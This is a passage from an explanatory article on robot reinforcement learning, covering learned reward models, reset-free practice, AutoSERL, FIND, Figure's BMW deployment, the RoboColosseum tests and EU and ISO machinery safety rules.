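The model was much better at ranking observations, putting pairs from the original policy's simulated attempts in the right order 80.1 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning can use the model's scores even if their absolute values are wrong, because the policy mainly needs to learn which of its actions led to more progress. A second model, trained to judge whether a task was complete, was right only 69.4 per cent of the time, and special training had hardly improved it.

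In simulation, reinforcement learning with the progress score raised a policy's success rate from 55.6 to 58.9 per cent, while the simulator's reward raised it to 60.7. With RoboReward, the rate fell to 53.4 per cent. The test was unfair to RoboReward, which learned to score whole episodes but here had to provide a new score every ten steps. The differences are also small, and each result comes from a single trained policy.

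Wu and colleagues trained the policy for their physical robots to copy recorded attempts, without using reinforcement learning. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks and had a model score them. The software repeated the best attempts in the training data, kept only the first part of some others and discarded the worst. The table shows successes out of 60.

| Task | Before | Scores from the general model | Scores from the specialized model |
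|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Opening a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pulling a tissue from its box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The team built its specialized reward model from Qwen3-VL, the general model. Training with Qwen3-VL's scores made the robot much worse at opening a drawer, so a poor reward model can be worse than none. The specialized model helped with all four tasks, but the team didn't compare it with a person marking each attempt as a success or a failure, which would take a few minutes for 60 attempts.

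### When a failure earns a reward

Lee and colleagues give examples of individual scoring mistakes. In one attempt to open a drawer, the gripper fell to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the full score of 5. It gave only 2 to an attempt that did open the drawer. An attempt that left a monkey hanging above the towel also got a 5. When the researchers prompted the model to describe the video of the first attempt, its description included a firm grasp and a pull, neither of which had clearly happened.

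These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur. Even a low error rate can matter, especially at the start of training. Suppose a model recognizes every success but wrongly approves 5 per cent of failures. If a robot succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, it will also receive about five false rewards, so nearly half of its rewards reinforce failures. Once it succeeds in 75 of 100 attempts, fewer than 2 per cent of its rewards are false. A reward model is therefore safer for improving a policy that already works fairly well than for teaching a new task.

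The calculation assumes that mistakes are random. Reward gaming would be worse, because the policy would learn to produce the images that the model misjudges, as happened with the fixed classifier on the Sawyer arm. In Wu and colleagues' simulated experiment, the share of pairs that the progress score ordered correctly rose from 80.1 to 93.4 per cent after training. If the policy had learned to exploit the score, its agreement with the simulator should have fallen. This is reassuring, but the policy had improved by only about three percentage points, and longer training would give it more opportunity to find errors.

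### Learning without resets

Even with a reward model, the drawer still has to be returned to its starting position between attempts. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues built R3L, a system that learned without resets or a hand-written reward. Its reward came from VICE, which learns to recognize success from a user's pictures.

Simply leaving out the resets did not work well in simulation, where a three-fingered hand had to move an object to a particular position. Even with a hand-written reward and exact measurements, the hand needed about 500,000 steps to do well in training, compared with 200,000 with resets. The resulting policy also failed when the researchers tested it from other starting positions. Once the object was near the goal it stayed there, so the hand got little practice at bringing it back from anywhere else. Besides clearing up after an attempt, a reset therefore determines which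 situations the robot practises.

R3L alternates between two policies. One learns to do the task, and the other is rewarded for producing unfamiliar situations, which moves the object away from the goal. On a physical hand, R3L learned to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target in 17 hours and to slide the beads on an abacus to within 2 cm of their targets in 5 hours. It succeeded from nearly all starting positions, and the researchers left the robot unattended during training.

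The physical experiments used a valve and a row of beads, which can't fall off the table. The researchers tested a loose object only in simulation, so the physical results depended partly on choosing tasks in which nobody had to retrieve a fallen object.

*Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) replaced this disturbance with a second policy, trained to undo the task that the first policy does. The system, MEDAL++, learns the reward from a small set of demonstrations. Practice on real robots raised success rates by 30 to 70 per cent compared with only copying the demonstrations. The method doesn't help with tasks that can't be undone, such as cutting or welding.

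### One demonstration in place of a supervisor

HIL-SERL relies on an operator who can take over at any moment. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, looked at when such operators intervene. They found that people step in when the arm hovers around one spot, when it keeps moving away from the target, or when an obstacle is in the way. The arm can also jam against the target. Their system, AutoSERL, handles these cases with rules based on a single recorded demonstration:

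1. A short window moves along the demonstrated path as the episode goes on.
2. If the hand is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, the software moves the hand back to the path.
3. If the hand makes no progress near the object for 20 steps, the software moves it to a preset safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration.
4. Once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the software stops intervening.

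The last rule matters because the demonstration may not be the best way to do the task. In the plug task, the person's demonstration took 99 steps, while the trained policy needed 54. When the team left the interventions on throughout the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined.

The next table gives the minutes of training each system needed to succeed in all 50 trials. The last column shows how well SERL, the same learning method without interventions, did after training for as long as AutoSERL. SERL and HIL-SERL each started with 20 demonstrations.

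| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL | SERL, successes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB stick | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Inserting a plug | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hanging up a coat hanger | 33 | 48 | 0 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Pulling a drawer with a hook | 45 | 45 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that a person need not correct the robot during training, at least for tasks like these. It also supports part of step 4, because SERL did badly without guidance. The guidance can come from a recording, but it still comes from a person originally.

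The setting was favourable. Objects started in the same position every time, so simply replaying the demonstration might also have done well, but the comparison doesn't include a replay. In a separate test with the plug, AutoSERL also beat SERL when the starting position varied by up to 3 cm. In the insertion tasks, the team let the robot's hand move only 3 cm to either side and rotate by only about half a degree. Someone also had to decide whether each training episode had succeeded, because AutoSERL does not replace the human reward.

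Without the third rule, the robot did worse than with no guidance, because following the path sometimes led it close to a jam. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration can't show how to recover when a task can fail in many ways.

### Choosing practice to suit the scene

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined automatic scoring with practice that needs few resets. Its system, FIND, leaves the scene as it is after an attempt, and a vision-language model identifies which of eight tasks are possible with the table in that state. If the drawer is open, for example, the robot can practise closing it.

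The software then favours tasks at which the robot has recently done badly. If p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at a task, the task's weight is

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where ε is a small minimum that keeps every task in rotation. The chance of choosing a task is its weight divided by the total for all tasks that are currently possible. With three possible tasks and recent success rates of 90, 60 and 30 per cent, the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so the robot practises the weakest task 58 per cent of the time.

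A vision-language model compares pictures taken before and after each attempt and classifies the attempt as a success or a failure. This classification is the reward for training a small policy that adds limited corrections to the actions of a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model. The robot uses a correction only when the software estimates that the correction will improve the result.

Over five training runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and someone had to rearrange the objects 30 times, usually because one had fallen into an awkward position. That is 93 per cent fewer manual resets than if someone had reset the objects after every attempt.

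Someone still had to be available, because the robot needed help every 12 minutes on average and never ran longer than 48 minutes without it. But the person didn't have to watch continuously. If each rearrangement took a minute, one person could look after several such robots, as in the grasping experiments.

The team chose GPT-5.6 Terra as the automatic judge. Its labels matched human labels on all 100 pairs of test pictures, while those of four other models matched on 95 to 98. Like the tests behind HIL-SERL's perfect results, this one was too small to rule out occasional errors. At the end of training, the judge's labels gave a success rate of 70.4 per cent, slightly below the figure from human labels, so the policy does not seem to have learned to get failures labelled as successes.

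FIND depends on preparation that the six hours don't include. People recorded 400 demonstrations, 50 for each task, and defined when each task was possible. They also chose tasks in reversible pairs, such as hanging up a mug and taking it down. Fang and colleagues point out that the method may not extend to tasks that leave the robot with nothing useful to practise next.

### What people still provided

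These systems remove some human work and move some of it to an earlier stage. FIND eliminated hundreds of resets and success labels that a person would otherwise have provided during practice. AutoSERL replaced many live corrections with a single demonstration. RoboReward still relies on human scores, and Figure's simulator on reward terms that people chose, but people made these judgements before the robot started.

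Doing the human work in advance can still be worthwhile. Suppose preparation takes 400 hours and serves 1,000 robots, each of which would otherwise need four hours of supervision. That is 24 minutes of preparation per robot. With only ten robots, it is 40 hours each, and supervision would take far less time. It is easier to spread the preparation over many uses with a reward model for many tasks than with a demonstration for one particular plug. However, people who do the work in advance can't respond to something nobody expected, such as a mug wedged behind the drawer.

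The safety claim in step 4 also remains largely untested. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues count collisions or broken parts, or discuss emergency stops. AutoSERL's path keeps away from obstacles and FIND limits the size of its corrections, which probably improves safety. But a person was available in the FIND experiment, and a robot that can practise without human corrections may still need someone who can switch it off.

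The table lists the main human contributions to each approach.

| Approach | Before practice | During practice | Work it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's walking policy | Simulator, reward code, examples of human walking | None on the physical robot | Practice on hardware |
| Eureka | Simulator, task description, measure of success | None | Writing and revising the reward |
| RoboReward | Scored videos, demonstrations, written instruction | Presumably resets | Scoring attempts |
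| Large Reward Models | Recordings of completed tasks, demonstrations | Presumably resets | Scoring attempts |
| R3L | Pictures of the goal, objects fixed in place | None | Resets and reward code |
| MEDAL++ | A small set of demonstrations | Minimal supervision | Most resets, reward code |
| AutoSERL | One demonstration, recovery points, workspace limits | Success labels | Live corrections |
| FIND | 400 demonstrations, reversible tasks, rules for when each is possible | 30 rearrangements in six hours | Success labels, most resets |

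## Robots at work: failures, feedback and rules

Most of the robots in these experiments were learning, often with researchers nearby. A robot that loads parts in a factory may not be learning, because its policy can stay fixed once training ends. A fixed policy needs no reward to run, so Step 2 of the argument applies to a working robot only when someone wants to train or update its policy. Step 3 still applies because parts wear out during ordinary work, although a robot with a fixed policy no longer tries random actions.

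### Learning between versions

Companies that describe how their robots improve tend to describe updates made between periods of work. Physical Intelligence, for instance, trains π∗0.6 between rounds of practice. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, an account of humanoid robots at a car plant in Spartanburg, reports lessons that went into the design of the company's next robot. It does not mention the robots learning on the production line.

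Keeping a working policy fixed avoids failures caused by exploration and makes testing easier. Figure wanted its robots to place parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles. If a robot tried something new in 5 per cent of cycles and a fifth of those attempts failed, exploration alone would cause failures in 1 per cent of cycles, and the robot would miss that target. Engineers can also test a single fixed version before installing it on every robot. If fifty robots each learned overnight, they would have fifty versions to test every morning.

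### What a workplace measures

Factories already measure much of what a reward would have to measure. At BMW, Figure's robots moved sheet-metal parts from racks or bins to a fixture, where other robots welded them. The company tracked three numbers:

- **Cycle time.** The requirement was 84 seconds in total, including 37 seconds for loading.
- **Placement accuracy.** This is the share of cycles in which the robot loaded all three parts correctly.
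- **Interventions.** Figure counted each time a person had to pause or reset the robot, and aimed for none in a shift.

Any of these could serve as a reward for training the next version, but they become less informative as the robot improves. At 84 seconds per cycle, a robot can complete about 428 cycles in a ten-hour shift. If it meets the accuracy target, it gets at most four wrong, so more than 420 earn the same score and the software has little basis for preferring one movement to another. Cycle time still varies, but rewarding speed alone could favour movements that bend the metal.

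Figure's intervention count also depends on the supervisor, because one who gives a struggling robot a minute to recover will record fewer interventions than one who steps in after ten seconds. A pause or reset marks only that something went wrong. An operator who steers the robot out of trouble, on site or remotely, also records a better action, which is why HIL-SERL could learn so much from takeovers. A customer's complaint about a dented panel is even harder to use than a pause or reset, because somebody has to find out which of the day's movements caused the dent.

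*Introducing PhAIL* describes a public test built around similar measures. One of four VLAs controls a Franka arm as it moves items from one box to another, and the operator doesn't know which one. The test measures how many items the arm moves per hour and how long it runs before it fails or needs help. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), which summarises the results as of April, reports that the best model reached 5 per cent of a person's throughput and ran for about four minutes between human assists.

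If each assist takes 30 seconds, one attendant could look after at most nine arms, which together would move less than half as many items as one person picking by hand. Longer working hours make up for some of this. Epoch AI, a research institute, says robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but can work 20 hours a day. At those speeds, a robot's 20-hour day equals between two and nearly seven hours of human work.

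### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure reports that over an 11-month deployment, its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars. It says they eventually worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. BMW Group also describes an earlier trial at the plant as successful, but it is not an independent source either, since it was a customer that chose to test the robots.

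The totals give little information about reliability. Figure calls its hardware failures "minimal" without giving a number, and Assembly Magazine noted that the company did not share data on how well the robots met their targets. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or an average of one every 150 seconds of running time. That is much slower than the required 84 seconds, but the robots may have spent the extra time waiting for the line. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, about 300 of the 30,000 cycles would have failed.

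*How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten sets of failure records covering 15 models of ground robot in military and rescue work. The average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, which would mean roughly 60 to 210 failures over 1,250 hours. Figure's robots probably failed less often, because they worked on a factory floor and benefited from 20 years of improvements in components. But "minimal" could describe five failures over 1,250 hours, an average of one every 250 hours, or 25 failures, an average of one every 50 hours.

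There is also no comparison group. The same records for a conventional industrial arm loading the same fixture would help readers judge whether a humanoid is reliable for this job.

Figure reports that the forearm failed most often. It had to fit three directions of movement into a small space without overheating. A circuit board inside it passed messages between the robot's main computer and the wrist motors. For the next model, Figure 03, the company removed this board and the moving cables, and connected each wrist motor controller directly to the main computer.

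Here a failure at work led to a documented improvement, but the improvement was new wiring, which required neither a reward function nor a demonstration. Figure writes that every logged intervention shaped how it designed, validated and built its robots, but it doesn't trace any particular intervention to a change in the policy. The π∗0.6 work comes closer to doing so, since labelled failures and corrections entered the data for the next version, though its published gains are averages over many attempts.

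The forearm failures seem to have come from a design weakness combined with ordinary wear. The policy could also have contributed, because unnecessary wrist movements would flex the cables and heat the motors. Engineers could check this by running a hand-written program on the same task and comparing how long the forearms last.

### Tests on shared robots

Researchers have begun to test policies outside the laboratories that trained them. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) call tests on real robots indispensable and aim to provide them on a large scale. *RoboArena* (2025) spread its tests across seven institutions instead of standardizing one set-up, and collected 612 pairwise comparisons of policies.

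The largest of these efforts, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran for 41 days in September and October 2026. It tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models on robots in offices, homes, libraries, food courts and factories. The robots were a cheap single arm, a research arm, a two-armed system and a Unitree G1 humanoid. The project hired up to 30 full-time operators to run the trials, reset the objects and judge the results, so even testing a fixed policy requires a lot of human work.

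In the project's "Open Track", the operator invents a task with whatever is at hand, and two systems attempt it in turn without having trained for it. The operator doesn't know which system is which. Over 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, the systems completed 30.7 per cent of attempts at tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 per cent of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10.

Because the tasks differ so much, a simple success rate would favour a system that happened to get easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimate the ability θ of each system and the difficulty β of each task together, using

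P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

A system has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 12 per cent chance if the difficulty is 2 units higher. When both systems fail a task, the software raises its estimate of the task's difficulty. It starts from the operators' difficulty ratings because most tasks get only two attempts.

General-purpose models did surprisingly well against vision-language-action models (VLAs). In 901 comparisons, the general-purpose model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and the rest were ties. This suggests that broad knowledge can replace some robot-specific training. But no system of either kind succeeded in more than 13 per cent of attempts in any of the six task categories, such as stacking or opening things.

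The five VLAs did much better after training on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same robot and at the same site as the test. The best one averaged 82.4 per cent on the cheap arm, 84 per cent on the research arm and 93.6 per cent with two arms, but no VLA completed any of the five tasks on the humanoid. The ranking of the VLAs also changed a great deal from one robot to another. Agreement between the rankings was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, so a good result on one robot is little help in choosing a policy for another. Epoch AI similarly advises against assuming that a skill transfers to a new setting unless a test has shown it.

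These results support the part of step 4 about task knowledge. A robot at a new site seems to need examples from that site, and people still provide them.

### Writing down success for twenty tasks

The tests with demonstrations are also relevant to step 2, because the team had to define success for all 20 tasks. It wrote a card for each task with the instruction, the starting arrangement, the time limit, the conditions for success and several conditions for partial progress. If an attempt meets s of the K partial conditions, its progress score is s/K. These cards could serve as shaped rewards if an operator or a reward model checked the conditions.

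In the laptop task, the research arm had to close a laptop. One policy, MolmoAct2, got the lid almost closed in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. Its average progress score was 80 per cent, and its success rate was 28 per cent. A policy trained on the progress score alone would gain little more by pushing the lid all the way down. Another policy, G0.5, touched the lid and began to lower it every time, but got it halfway down only once. An engineer could not tell from its success rate of zero where the movement stops.

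### Dangerous behaviour on a working robot

Operators could stop any attempt that risked damaging the robot or the objects around it. The team ended two tests early, stopping LingBot-VLA v2 after one attempt at a drawer task and GR00T N1.7 after nine attempts at a microwave task. Both tasks used the two-armed robot.

This is unusually good evidence for distinguishing dangerous learned behaviour from worn hardware. G0.5 had learned from the same demonstrations and succeeded in every attempt at both tasks on the same type of robot. That type of robot could do the work safely, so the danger probably came from the policies. Demonstrations recorded by people on site were not enough to make every policy safe.

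In these tests, the operators protected the robots but didn't teach them anything, because the policies stayed fixed. The tests are therefore a partial example of the protection expected from step 4. Nguyen and colleagues don't report what would have broken if nobody had intervened, and teams are unlikely to let a robot damage equipment such as a microwave to find out.

The average score also doesn't show how many attempts were dangerous. An attempt that an operator stops for safety gets zero, the same as one in which the robot never moves usefully. If a robot meets three of four conditions and then starts to crush the object, its score falls from 0.75 to 0. That penalty is sensible, but a separate count of safety stops per 100 attempts would be more useful than the average to someone deciding whether to put the robot in a kitchen.

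### Why failed attempts should be public

In *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, O'Shei (2026) reports that the RoboColosseum partners plan to publish every attempt, including failures. He argues that collections of successful recordings don't show a robot how to recover when it slips or drops something. The RoboReward team had to create its failure examples from successful videos. Real failures would probably be better, because a gripper that narrowly misses a drawer handle looks different from a successful recording that stops early.

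Complete records would also help readers check claims about reliability. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, criticizes the usual practice of testing a policy 25 times or fewer per condition, almost always without stating the uncertainty. RoboColosseum reports standard errors, but it also uses 25 attempts for each policy and task. At that number, even a perfect score could come from a policy with a true success rate of about 89 per cent. According to NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, 90 per cent success over 70 attempts is compatible with a true rate from 80.5 to 95.9 per cent. Narrowing that range to about four points takes 1,030 attempts.

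Running so many physical attempts is expensive, but choosing them well reduces the number needed. RoboColosseum's software favours pairs of systems whose relative ability is most uncertain. This way, 400 to 500 comparisons gave about 90 per cent agreement with the full ranking, while random pairing needed roughly 1,000. Shared records can reduce the number of attempts further, since a team that can inspect an earlier failure may not have to repeat it.

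PhAIL already publishes its attempts, and according to Nebius, which supports the project, each comes with video, robot measurements and scoring logs. Commercial operators have less reason to do the same, because a log of failures may help competitors or put off customers. To answer the questions that Figure's account leaves open, a log would have to include the policy version, every stop and broken part, whether the engineers changed the policy or the hardware afterwards, and the hours of operation, which are needed to calculate a failure rate.

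### What safety rules require

The European Union's new machinery rules, Regulation 2023/1230, generally apply from 20 January 2027. They include requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from the intended changes in behaviour. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

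The regulation requires an outside body to assess a self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. A learned policy that only places sheet metal would probably avoid this requirement if a separate, conventional system stopped the arm. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety controls.

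The rules are less clear for a policy that stays fixed during work and changes only through updates. An update could be a "substantial modification", which is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A company that plans regular updates can try to cover them in its original assessment, but the movements of a policy that nobody has trained yet are hard to assess.

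ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. It relies on measures such as protective stops and limits on speed, force and space. These measures can work whichever policy is running, so engineers don't have to prove that every learned movement is harmless. They still have to reassess the installation if an update sends the arm somewhere new or has it carry a sharper object.

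Both sets of rules require ways for people to stop a dangerous machine, which supports the protective part of step 4, but neither requires a person to score the robot's attempts or show it the task.
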